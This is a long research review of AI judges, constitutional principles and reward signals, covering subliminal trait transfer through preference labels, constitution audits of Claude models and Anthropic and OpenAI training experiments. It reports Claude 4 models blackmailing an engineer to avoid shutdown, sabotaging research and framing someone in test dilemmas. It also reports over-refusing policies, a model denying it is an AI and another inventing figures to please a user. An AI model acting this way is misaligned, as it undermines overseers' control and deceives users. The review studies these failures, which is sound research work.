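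A bias can pass through even sparser data. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher that preferred a certain kind of picture produced numerical labels for an unrelated task. A student from the same reference model acquired part of that preference when trained on the labels. The student's wording also changed. In one condition, it was closer to the teacher's than an ordinary student's was on 168 examples, and the ordinary student's was closer on 71.

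In both cases the teacher wrote the data. A judge only picks between responses that the policy has written, so it has much less opportunity to pass on a trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait could still get through. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and another copy, told that it loved cats, lions or pandas, acted as the judge. The researchers calculated how much this instruction raised the probability that the judge assigned to each sequence. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the first copy on these pairs.

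To measure the effect, they trained a second model on the same pairs with the labels swapped, then asked both models 50 times, with varied wording, to choose a favourite from five animals. The table shows how often the normally trained model gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the model trained on swapped labels did. If there were no effect, this would happen about 50% of the time.

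| How the judge chose | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| From changes in probability | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| In writing, with the preference in its instructions | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| In writing, with the preference in its instructions and weights | 2% | 84% | 62% |

The preference for cats and lions reached the trained model when the researchers used the judge's internal probabilities. In the other two rows, the judge saw two sequences and said which it preferred, which is closer to how developers collect labels. The researchers describe the second row as a failure to transmit the preference. But 0% means that the model trained on swapped labels gave cats the higher probability on every question, which isn't the same as no effect. Each figure compares only one pair of trained models, and Zhong's 60 self-rewarding runs showed how much chance can affect a single run.

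According to the paper's abstract, the trait can strengthen when training is repeated. This happened for all three animals when the models imitated the preferred sequences. When they learned from pairs, as in the table, the effect weakened in the second round.

### A judge's scores in reinforcement learning

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) came closer to how developers use judges as rewards, and they repeated every experiment at least eight times. They trained two very small students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers for each prompt, and the judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. Training reinforced the lists that scored above the average for their prompt. The judge was normally the same model as the student, with a preference for one animal added through instructions or fine-tuning.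 For each run, they trained a matching student with a judge that preferred a different animal, and compared the two students.

The preference reached the student in 17 of 46 valid settings, but the effect was typically slight. In a representative case, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed between the students by a factor of 1.07. The researchers sampled answers in twelve settings, and the animal that a student named when asked changed in only two of them. Given the number of tests, those two results could be due to chance.

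A further experiment gives good evidence that the judge's preference caused the shift. The researchers scored every list with both judges and split the reward into what the judges shared, c, and half the difference between them, s:

reward = c + α × s

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary reward, and setting it to 0 removes only what is specific to one judge. In the two settings tested, α = 0 eliminated the transfer, although training still changed the students just as much overall.

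Their theory explains why the trait gets through in some settings and not others. Let d be half the difference between the two judges' scores for a list, after comparing each score with the rest of its group. Let k be how much reinforcing that list would strengthen the student's preference for the first animal. Over the first training step, with N lists and learning rate η, the effect is approximately

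η × N × corr(d, k) × σ(d) × σ(k)

where corr is the correlation and σ the standard deviation. A judge can have a strong preference (large d) and still have no effect if the lists it favours are not the ones that shift the student. The lists needn't have anything to do with animals. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and some animals made them favour larger numbers.

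When the judge came from the other model family, its scores still reflected the preference, but the student did not clearly pick it up in any setting. Judges with 8 billion parameters also had no detectable effect, even when they came from the student's own family, so sharing a family was not enough. The risk seems greatest when the judge and the policy are copies of one model, as they are when a model scores its own answers.

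Kim and Choi also replaced the animals with traits that a developer would not want. They told judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and compared each with a judge told to love the opposite trait or neutrality. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. By the end of training, the trait had measurably shifted in six of twelve settings, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The strongest shift was towards harshness in Qwen, while Llama showed no clear effect in five of its six settings. The students' choices between self-descriptions shifted by a percentage point or less, if at all.

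This is the closest evidence that an undesirable trait can pass through scores alone, but the setup was quite different from harm training. The judge's score was how likely it would have been to write the same list, whereas a developer would ask it to assess harm by applying a principle. The content of real responses would also usually affect the score far more than incidental patterns in the wording.

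The judge's attitude was only part of what mattered. Transfer occurred in five of six settings when the judge was told it loved the animal, three when it was told it hated the animal, and two when it was told it had only read about the animal. The direction came mostly from the animal's name being in the prompt. A judge's instructions may therefore influence a student in ways that their meaning wouldn't predict.

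### Correcting the bias before training

Some biases can be trained out of a judge. To train their debiased judges, Zhou and colleagues began with 100 examples of each bias, for which GPT-4o explained how to tell real quality from the misleading feature. The judge first learned to imitate these explanations. Reinforcement learning on further pairs then rewarded it for choosing the better response despite the misleading feature. The method needs pairs where the better response is already known, and these are easier to make when the misleading feature is an added apology than when the responses differ by a subtle harm.

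Preference training can produce a biased policy even when the judge is unbiased. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that training can amplify a bias that correlates with response quality, even when raters don't favour the bias itself.

A developer can also use Kim and Choi's method to check a particular pairing of judge and policy before training. The judge scores responses from the untrained policy twice, once with an instruction to favour a trait such as harshness and once with an instruction to favour its opposite. The developer then calculates whether the difference in scores would push the policy towards the trait. In the twelve settings with undesirable traits, the three pairings with the weakest predicted push showed no transfer at any point in training. The other nine all moved in the predicted direction at first, but two had reversed by the end, so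 a developer would need to repeat the check as the policy changes.

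## Whether written principles capture what people intend

Even an unbiased judge would train the wrong behaviour if its principles differed from what people wanted. In *Constitutional AI* the researchers wrote the principles themselves. Since then, developers have also asked the public for principles, and had models infer them from human choices or write new ones for each case.

### One broad aim or a list of harms

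A developer can list particular harms, or state one broad aim and let the judge model work out what it implies. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They chose five things an assistant should not express: desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and an insistence on its own identity. They wrote four principles for each. A pretrained judge with 175 billion parameters used these principles to compare pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then had the judge relabel the same pairs under a general constitution, which they sum up as "do what's best for humanity", and trained a second reward model on the new labels.

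Only the principles changed, so any difference between the two reward models comes from the wording. Averaged over nine tests of such traits, the specific principles did slightly better. The general ones came close on several traits, but on self-identity they led the reward model to prefer the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspect this is because self-identity has less to do with the good of humanity. The general principles also seemed to work on these traits when the reward model had 175 billion parameters, but not at 52 billion or below.

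The general constitution consisted of nine phrasings, and the researchers drew one at random for each pair of responses. Three are about whether the AI puts humanity ahead of its own interests or desires, and another three are about which response is less of a threat or risk to humanity. These six come close to naming the traits in the tests, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks that a model can derive good behaviour from a truly general aim. A long list of principles can also be less varied than its length suggests. *C3AI* (2025) cut 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 before training on them, and the 15 still included both "Humanity First" and "Less Humanity Threat".

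Kundu and colleagues then trained policies, one of them with a reward model that combined the general principles with human labels of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found this policy about as helpful as one trained with the principles from *Constitutional AI*, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less interest in power or survival. However, it stopped giving opinions, although the principles did not require this. When the researchers asked whether it would say that a country should welcome immigrants, it answered that AI systems should not express opinions on social and moral issues.

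One reader of "do what's best for humanity" could defend that answer, while another could object that humanity is better off with assistants that take a stand. Kundu and colleagues' approach leaves the interpretation to the model, which they call a "potentially huge problem". They expect the interpretation to vary with language and era, and to depend on the pretraining data in some complex way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with legal interpretation, adds that a developer may struggle to detect a slant in the model's interpretation before release.

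### Principles that the public votes on

If the developer's choice of principles seems arbitrary, one answer is to ask more people. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults propose rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, though the researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. They then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because their model could not do it.

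To choose among the 275, they sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The cut-off was 0.723. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74 and gets in. If 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree, it scores 0.59 and stays out, although about 85% of all participants support it. (The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller.)

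The formula stops a majority from overruling a sizeable minority, but it also favours statements that are hard to disagree with. People with very different ideas of respect can all vote for "AI should be respectful". The researchers turned that statement into "Choose the response that is most respectful". The judge then had to decide what respect requires, and also how to settle conflicts between principles, since the voting did not rank them.

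About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, down to the random seeds. The two did equally well in mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness. On harmlessness, raters slightly favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution, by 22 Elo points, which means choosing it about 53% of the time. That difference was barely significant. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", but its text treats it as harmlessness.)

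The models differed more in how they handled awkward questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists are confident that it was real. When they asked about legalising murder, it advised against doing so. The other model refused to discuss either question.

On questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers matched those of Americans slightly less well than the other model's did, by two or three points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had voted for an impartial assistant, which need not share their views, so the model may have been doing what they wanted, though the result is a failure if the aim was a model that resembles the public.

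### Narrow questions in place of one verdict

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI argue that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" gives the judge too much discretion. So they start from a detailed policy that sets out which requests are unsafe and how the assistant should respond to each kind. The ideal response is a short apology and a plain refusal for a request for criminal advice, but a gentler reply that acknowledges the user's distress when the user expresses a wish to self-harm.

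The researchers break the policy down into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" or "complies with at least part of the request". A judge, which they call the grader, gives the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where the reward model has learned only about helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the grader (or a combination of several), and each w is a weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranked the responses by the policy's rules, and minimised

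loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse response) − R(better response))

which falls to zero once the better response leads by at least one point. With only about 20 weights for each kind of request, a laptop can fit them in minutes.

Asking the grader a separate question about each feature of a response makes it harder for one feature to hide another. As an invented example, suppose that an apology has a weight of +0.5 and disallowed content has a weight of −4, and a response apologises but gives the harmful instructions anyway. If the grader is 99% sure of the apology and 95% sure of the disallowed content, the two together contribute about −3.3. The apology still adds about half a point, but it no longer affects the judgement of the instructions unless it also misleads the grader on that question.

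Mu and colleagues compared three models. Researchers on the team, who knew the written policy well, labelled the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

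F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it counts both kinds of mistake equally. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal might still choose the human labels. Llama Guard 2, an automated safety checker from Meta, flagged 4.8% of the rule-based policy's responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, compared with 1.2% of the human-label policy's responses.

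These rules describe what a refusal should look like much more precisely than "less harmful" does, but they cover only what their writers thought of. They would not catch a missing maximum dose unless somebody had written a question about doses. The researchers assume the relevant people have already settled the policy, and they say the method suits behaviour that is explicit and easy to judge.

### Principles inferred from people's choices

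People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to explain the choice. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, therefore run the usual procedure backwards. They start from a set of human preference labels and search for a short list of principles that would lead a judge to give the same labels:

find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises agreement between the judge's labels under c and the original labels

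The search has five steps. First, a language model looks at one pair of responses at a time and proposes principles that might explain the human choice, such as "select the more polite output". This produces many near-duplicates, so in the second step the researchers group principles with similar meanings, and in the third they pick one at random from each group. In the fourth step, a model judges whether each remaining principle favours the first response in a pair, favours the second, or isn't relevant, and repeats this for every pair. The last step keeps the principles that agreed with the human choice more often than they disagreed, drops any relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by agreements minus disagreements, and returns the top few.

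A person can read and edit the resulting constitution, which isn't possible with a reward model. In one application, the researchers studied two groups whose preferences between chatbots differed from the average. The constitutions suggested that one group liked concise answers, while the other often wanted more detailed descriptions. The researchers had only 30 preference pairs for one group and 80 for the other, so they had none left to test these explanations on new choices from the same people.

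### Principles that the judge writes for each case

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave the judge even more freedom. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called self-principled critique tuning. The judge reads a question and the candidate responses, writes principles for that case, uses them to criticise each response, and scores each one from 1 to 10.

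An early experiment suggested that having a judge write its own principles wouldn't work without help. GPT-4o chose the better response 76.1% of the time on one benchmark with no principles, and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. On a second benchmark, its accuracy fell from 56.0% to 55.6%. We would expect these results if the circularity objection were right, but Gemma-2-27B, a smaller Google model, gained five points on the first benchmark. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the correct verdict, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.8% and 57.5%. This filter relied on the answer key, so the result shows that useful principles existed, but not that the judge could find them by itself.

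The training method teaches the judge, which starts as Gemma-2-27B, to find them. In the first stage, the judge makes several attempts at each example. The researchers discard the attempts that pick the wrong response, along with any example that the judge always gets right, and fine-tune the judge on the rest. Because some examples are too hard for it, they also give it one attempt with the right answer in the prompt. These hints sometimes led it to take shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the judge receives a reward of +1 if it gives the highest score to the response labelled best, and −1 otherwise.

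The trained judge averaged 69.9% over several benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles. The researchers raised the trained judge's average to 71.0% by having it produce 32 sets of principles and scores and summing the scores. Training another model to discard the weaker half first raised the average to 72.8%. None of these benchmarks was only about harm, and the researchers left using the judge to train policies to future work.

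When a judge writes its principles only after seeing the responses, a developer can't review them in advance. What people want affects the judge only through the training labels. The developer could read a sample of the principles afterwards, but training rewards the judge for its verdict, so nothing requires the stated principle to be a good reason for that verdict.

Models can also help write a constitution that people then review. Anthropic's 2026 constitution lists several Claude models among its contributors. Such a text may be easier for a Claude judge to apply than one written without Claude's help. But if Claude models tend to overlook some kind of harm, Claude contributors are unlikely to notice that the document leaves it out.

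### Predicting people's verdicts on new cases

Whoever writes the principles, a developer needs a way to check that they capture what people intended. At least five tests are possible: whether the principles predict human verdicts on new cases, whether changing a principle changes the verdicts as intended, whether different readers apply the text the same way, whether people still endorse the verdicts after thinking about them, and whether the verdicts still match what people intended after training.

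The best result on predicting people's judgements of harm comes from Kundu and colleagues, who collected 500 pairs of responses for which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the less harmful one. The largest reward model trained on labels from the general principles picked that response more often than a reward model trained on human labels of helpfulness and harm. However, pairs on which four people agree are probably easier to judge than most.

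Findeis and colleagues inferred constitutions from 65 human choices between answers to everyday requests, then tested the constitutions on 65 new choices. GPT-4o agreed with people about equally often with and without a constitution. It already shared most of their preferences, so the result can't show whether the constitutions captured those preferences.

Even a high score on new cases isn't enough, because a principle can fit the labels by naming a side effect of what people care about. Suppose that people compare 100 pairs of replies about painkillers and always choose the one that states the maximum dose. Stating the dose takes extra words, so the chosen reply is also the longer one in 85 of the pairs. One candidate principle is to choose the reply that states the dose, and the judge applies it correctly four times out of five. The other is to choose the longer reply, which the judge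 never gets wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

| Principle | All 100 pairs | 85 pairs where the chosen reply is longer | 15 pairs where it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the reply that states the dose | 80 correct | 68 correct | 12 correct |
| Choose the longer reply | 85 correct | 85 correct | 0 correct |

The length principle reconstructs more of the labels. It would also rank higher in the last step of Inverse Constitutional AI, because it gives 70 more right answers than wrong ones, while the other principle gives 60 more. Testing on new pairs from the same source would not reveal the flaw, because complete replies would be longer there too. A policy trained on the length principle would learn to pad its answers, whether or not they included the dose. DeepSeek's training has the same weakness, since the judge earns +1 whenever it picks the labelled winner, whichever of the two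 principles it uses.

Findeis and colleagues found principles of this kind in real data. In two large datasets, a rule to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to nearly every pair of responses and matched 57% to 58% of the human choices to which it applied. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to fewer pairs, but matched 62% to 73% of those choices in three datasets. The researchers doubt that the annotators consciously preferred wordy answers. They note that their method can show only a correlation, and that several different constitutions may explain the same labels equally well.

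### Changing a principle to see what happens

The two painkiller principles lead to different verdicts on the 15 pairs where the complete reply is shorter. A developer can write more pairs like these, or keep the same pairs and change the principle. If the judge is applying a rule about doses, deleting that rule should change its verdicts on replies that omit the dose, but not on other replies.

In an extreme version of this test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the human labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, and inferred a constitution from the reversed choices. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without this constitution and 66% of the time with it. In a larger run with 324 test pairs, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The principles clearly changed the verdicts, but a judge that gave the opposite of its usual answer would have scored 73% in the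 first run. Some of the shortfall may come from reducing many choices to a few principles, and some may come from GPT-4o's tendency to favour better answers despite the constitution.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even though it used the constitutions GPT-4o had written. In a small artificial test, it had followed simpler rules, such as preferring cats to dogs or lemon ice cream to raspberry. A judge can therefore follow a principle in one setting and revert to its own preferences in another. Being easy to steer is also a risk, because a judge that follows a reversed principle will also follow a mistaken one.

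*Collective Constitutional AI* makes a similar comparison between models trained on two different constitutions. The public constitution includes a principle favouring responses that are accessible and flexible towards people with disabilities, and the model trained on it showed less bias about disability than the other model. Huang and colleagues suggest that this principle may explain why the difference was comparatively large in that category. But bias was also lower in the other eight categories tested. Since about half the ideas in the two constitutions differed, the experiment can't show which principle caused which change. Changing one principle at a time could show this, but it would require many more training runs.

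### Whether different readers agree on what the text means

If two careful readers apply the same principle differently, the text hasn't settled what it requires. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases in OpenAI's model specification, a long public document on how its models should behave. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then used models to write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, which sets responsible creativity against moral instruction, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

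Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each read the full specification and judged whether each answer complied with it, broke it or was ambiguous. Any two of these judges agreed about 70% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the principles.

How a developer combines such verdicts matters a great deal. On the requests where the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases when a failure required a majority of the judges, and in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. The researchers also found the reverse problem, where very different answers all passed. A reward based on compliance would then not favour the best of them.

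The requests were meant to be difficult, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. The judges were models from 2025, and newer models may agree more about what the specification means. But the researchers found several contradictions between its rules, and better interpretation can't resolve those. Agreement also doesn't show that an interpretation is the intended one, because judges can share a view that people don't.

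Narrower rules seem to help. In the OpenAI study, human annotators and an automated labeller each decided whether a request called for a plain refusal, a gentler one or a full answer. They agreed on between 85% and 96% of requests, depending on the type. The grader still had to be capable enough to apply the rules. The largest grader answered 93.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, on examples the researchers had used to tune the wording, while a much smaller one got 68% right and the smallest 44%. Constitutions from Inverse Constitutional AI transferred fairly well from GPT-4o to Claude models, with some loss of accuracy.

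### Whether people stand by the verdicts

A person's first choice isn't always the one they would defend. When OpenAI asked annotators to rank replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies with the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. A principle of rewarding replies with that number would have predicted those annotators' choices well, but they would presumably have rejected it if asked about a user in Kenya.

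Researchers could test this directly by showing people a judge's verdict, the principle behind it and the best arguments on each side, letting them discuss it, and then asking whether they accept the verdict. None of the studies in this section did this. Huang and colleagues' participants voted on rules and never saw how a judge would apply them. A participant who voted for an objective assistant might be pleased with its answer about the moon landing but annoyed when it declined a political question.

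The OpenAI researchers who labelled responses for Mu and colleagues came closer, because they knew the policy thoroughly and looked at actual behaviour. Their labels show that the trained model behaved much as people on the team intended, but can't show that users, or the people the policy is meant to protect, would agree. Reflection would not remove every disagreement about harm, since people also differ in their values.

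### Whether the match survives training

Principles can pass all of these tests and still produce a policy that nobody intended. OpenAI's annotators had clear instructions and months of experience with similar ones, but the policy trained on their labels refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data was imbalanced. The instructions asked for varied responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the safe prompts should include a bad refusal. Only a third of them did, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model learned to score refusals highly in general. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of its data. The human-label policy in the table above comes from a second attempt, in which the researchers added a refusal to every safe prompt as a bad example.

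The instructions were lost when the labels were used to train a reward model, and a judge's labels would have to go through the same step. Rule-based rewards skip this step when training for safety. The grader scores each response during training, so it penalises a needless refusal as soon as the policy produces one. However, as with direct scoring in general, the policy can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

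The length of training also matters. Kundu and colleagues trained one policy on the general principles with no helpfulness labels. After 250 steps, crowdworkers found it as harmless as the policy trained with the principles from *Constitutional AI*. The policy then became evasive, and by step 500 its harmlessness rating had fallen, partly because the raters again had instructions to penalise evasion. An automated harmfulness score improved throughout. The principles and the reward model did not change between steps 250 and 500, so checking them would not have revealed the difference.

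Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct way to measure whether their models followed the constitutions, but they showed each model some principles that appeared only in the public constitution. The public model tended to agree with these principles, and in one case the other model replied that it doesn't have principles in that sense. But a model can agree with a principle and still break it when responding to a user's request, so a test of adherence has to examine the model's behaviour.

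## Evidence from models already in use

Most of the training experiments described so far used small or old models, but researchers could change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed. Released assistants have been through a company's full training, and researchers can test them in long conversations with software tools, which reveal some harms that don't show up in short exchanges. But outside researchers can't retrain a released model without the judge's reward to see what difference the reward made.

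If a newer Claude breaks fewer rules, even Anthropic may struggle to tell whether the reward signal is the cause. The company aligns Claude with documents about its constitution, example conversations that demonstrate good responses, and reinforcement learning in a range of environments, and reports that all three reduce misbehaviour. Claude's general abilities also improve between releases, which could have the same effect.

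### An audit of 205 rules

In March 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, published an audit of how well Claude models follow their constitution. Semafor reported in *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) that the researchers divided the constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models were much less likely to break them.

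Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make the model under test break each rule. It used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the other parts, for up to 30 turns. A Claude judge scored each transcript on 38 dimensions. If a transcript scored high enough on any of certain dimensions, copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read it alongside the constitution and decided whether the violation was real. The lead researcher spot-checked transcripts, but Claude models did nearly all the grading.

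The write-up gives a violation rate for each model and, for four of the models, a list of violations. The two don't always match.

| Model | Stated violation rate | Violations listed | Listed violations as a share of 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | highlights only | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.9% | 15 | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.4% | 9 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 7 | 3.4% |
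| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 4 | 2.0% |

The order is the same either way, and the gap between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be due to chance. The differences among the newest models are less certain, because four violations in 205 tests give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%, which includes the figures for both Opus models.

More than half of the improvement came before Anthropic's current method of teaching the constitution. Anthropic has applied that method to every released model since Opus 4.5, but the rate had already fallen from 15.0% to 7.3% (or 3.9%) by Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model. Other changes in training must explain that part of the drop, and the audit can't separate the effects of documents, examples and rewards on the rest.

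Anthropic may have trained these models against similar automated audits, which would make good results less informative. When a reader raised this, the lead researcher replied that someone on the relevant Anthropic team thought the audit differed enough from the company's internal methods to be interesting.

### The failures that remained

Many of the remaining violations occurred where the constitution's instructions conflict. Under the constitution, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but it must also follow most instructions from the business that deploys it. Four of the seven violations listed for Opus 4.6 were false claims about its identity. In one, the model posed as a customer-service employee called Megan Rivera and denied being an AI five times, until the user threatened to close their account. The researchers suggest that such failures may come from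 the specification rather than the training. A judge could apply the text carefully and still reward the wrong behaviour if it prioritised the wrong instruction.

Other failures depended on how the user phrased the request. Sonnet 4.6 refused to explain how strangulation injures the body when asked directly, but gave extensive forensic detail when the request sounded educational. It also gave sensitive information to people who claimed a professional qualification but not to others, although anyone can make that claim. The apology experiments suggest that a judge that reacts to wording could train a model to behave this way, but the audit doesn't show that a reward caused these failures.

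The researchers also used a second tool, SURF, which searches for single prompts that reliably produce violations. They ran it on 55 high-priority rules and confirmed 106 violations by Sonnet 4.6, of which 72% involved made-up information. In one case, a user asked for a savings calculation and insisted that the answer be $154.47. The model correctly worked out $132.42, then invented an adjustment to reach the user's figure. A judge that didn't check the arithmetic could easily approve that answer. Because SURF looks for the prompts most likely to produce violations, the 106 it found are a poor guide to how often users would encounter one.

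An audit that finds no violations of a set of rules doesn't guarantee that the model always obeys them. The audit found that Opus 4.6 never broke the constitution's absolute prohibitions. But the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes a case where the model recognised in its reasoning that a synthesis would produce fentanyl and still gave detailed guidance. Anthropic also reports there that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely overall as Opus 4.5, with increases in some areas. This is consistent with the small gap between the two models in the audit.

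### How Anthropic changed the training

*Teaching Claude why* is Anthropic's own account of the training that the audit could only observe from outside. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes did something harmful in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had used ordinary chat, but in the dilemmas they acted on their own through software tools. The company then tried several kinds of training data and measured the effect on three such tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

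The most obvious approach was to train on similar dilemmas. Claude generated the scenarios, and a judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had not taken the unethical option. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that supplied the reward in Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. Anthropic believes this was because the preference model, like Claude at the time, was "not well calibrated" about appropriate behaviour in this setting.

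Anthropic then added instructions about ethics and transparency when generating the responses, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant avoided the unethical option in both sets of transcripts, so a judge that checked only for this would have passed every transcript. But with the instructions, the assistant more often explained why the option was wrong, and training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

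The most efficient data looked quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the prompts and a first response to each. A new instance then read the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the response to follow that section more closely.

| Training data | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
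|---|---|
| No additional training (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, selected by a judge | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, best added instructions | about 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewrite | about 1% |

The advice data matched the results of the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and nearly all of its benefit came from the final rewrite. In this experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on data it had written and improved itself, which is a clear case of self-judgement. The model misbehaved in 22% of the tests, but it could evidently recognise better behaviour when given the relevant principle and a chance to revise.

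This supports the idea that a model can judge better than it behaves, but it is stronger evidence for critique and revision than for rewards, because most of the experiments trained the model to imitate the improved responses. Anthropic says it has used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects, provided the rewards were appropriate. The harms were also blatant, and Sonnet 4 presumably knew that blackmail was wrong. A model that doesn't notice a missing dose would have no reason to add it in a rewrite.

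Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, both written by language models. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. A finished model's good behaviour is therefore harder to attribute to the reward, because some of it was there before the reward was applied.

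The scores came from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic therefore prefers tests that differ from the training data, and it cautions that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the current dilemmas doesn't guarantee that it will behave safely in other situations.

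### Changing only the reward at OpenAI

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an experiment by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues that isolates the effect of the reward. They tested whether rewarding good behaviour in one kind of situation improves behaviour in others. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in areas such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and the reward depended on them.

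The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the usual data with the same amount of computing. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

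Those gains could have come from the conversations, so the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it only for being helpful and following instructions. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with the trait-based reward improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on what the reward measured. None of the evidence from released models shows a cause this clearly.

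In one of the paper's examples, a user says they are stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, without a doctor's help and asks for calming films. The comparison model recommends films but gives no warning. The trait-trained model first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and suggests talking to a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose gradually. A single example chosen by the researchers can't show how often this happens, but the trait-trained model also did better on the health evaluations, with especially large gains in accuracy, avoiding errors and clinically appropriate guidance.

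Training without any health or science conversations still improved the health results. When the trait-based conversations were only about health, the model also improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A judge may therefore not have to recognise every harm during training, because good behaviour can spread to cases the reward never covered. But the effects of a mistaken reward could also spread beyond the cases a developer checks.

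The final scores came from a mixture of public and internal evaluations with different grading methods. Physicians wrote the rubrics for one of the main health tests, HealthBench, so its standard of good advice didn't come from a model. A specialist reading the replies might still notice a harm that the rubric leaves out. The controls changed what the reward measured but not which model applied it, so they don't show how much a better or worse judge would have changed the result.

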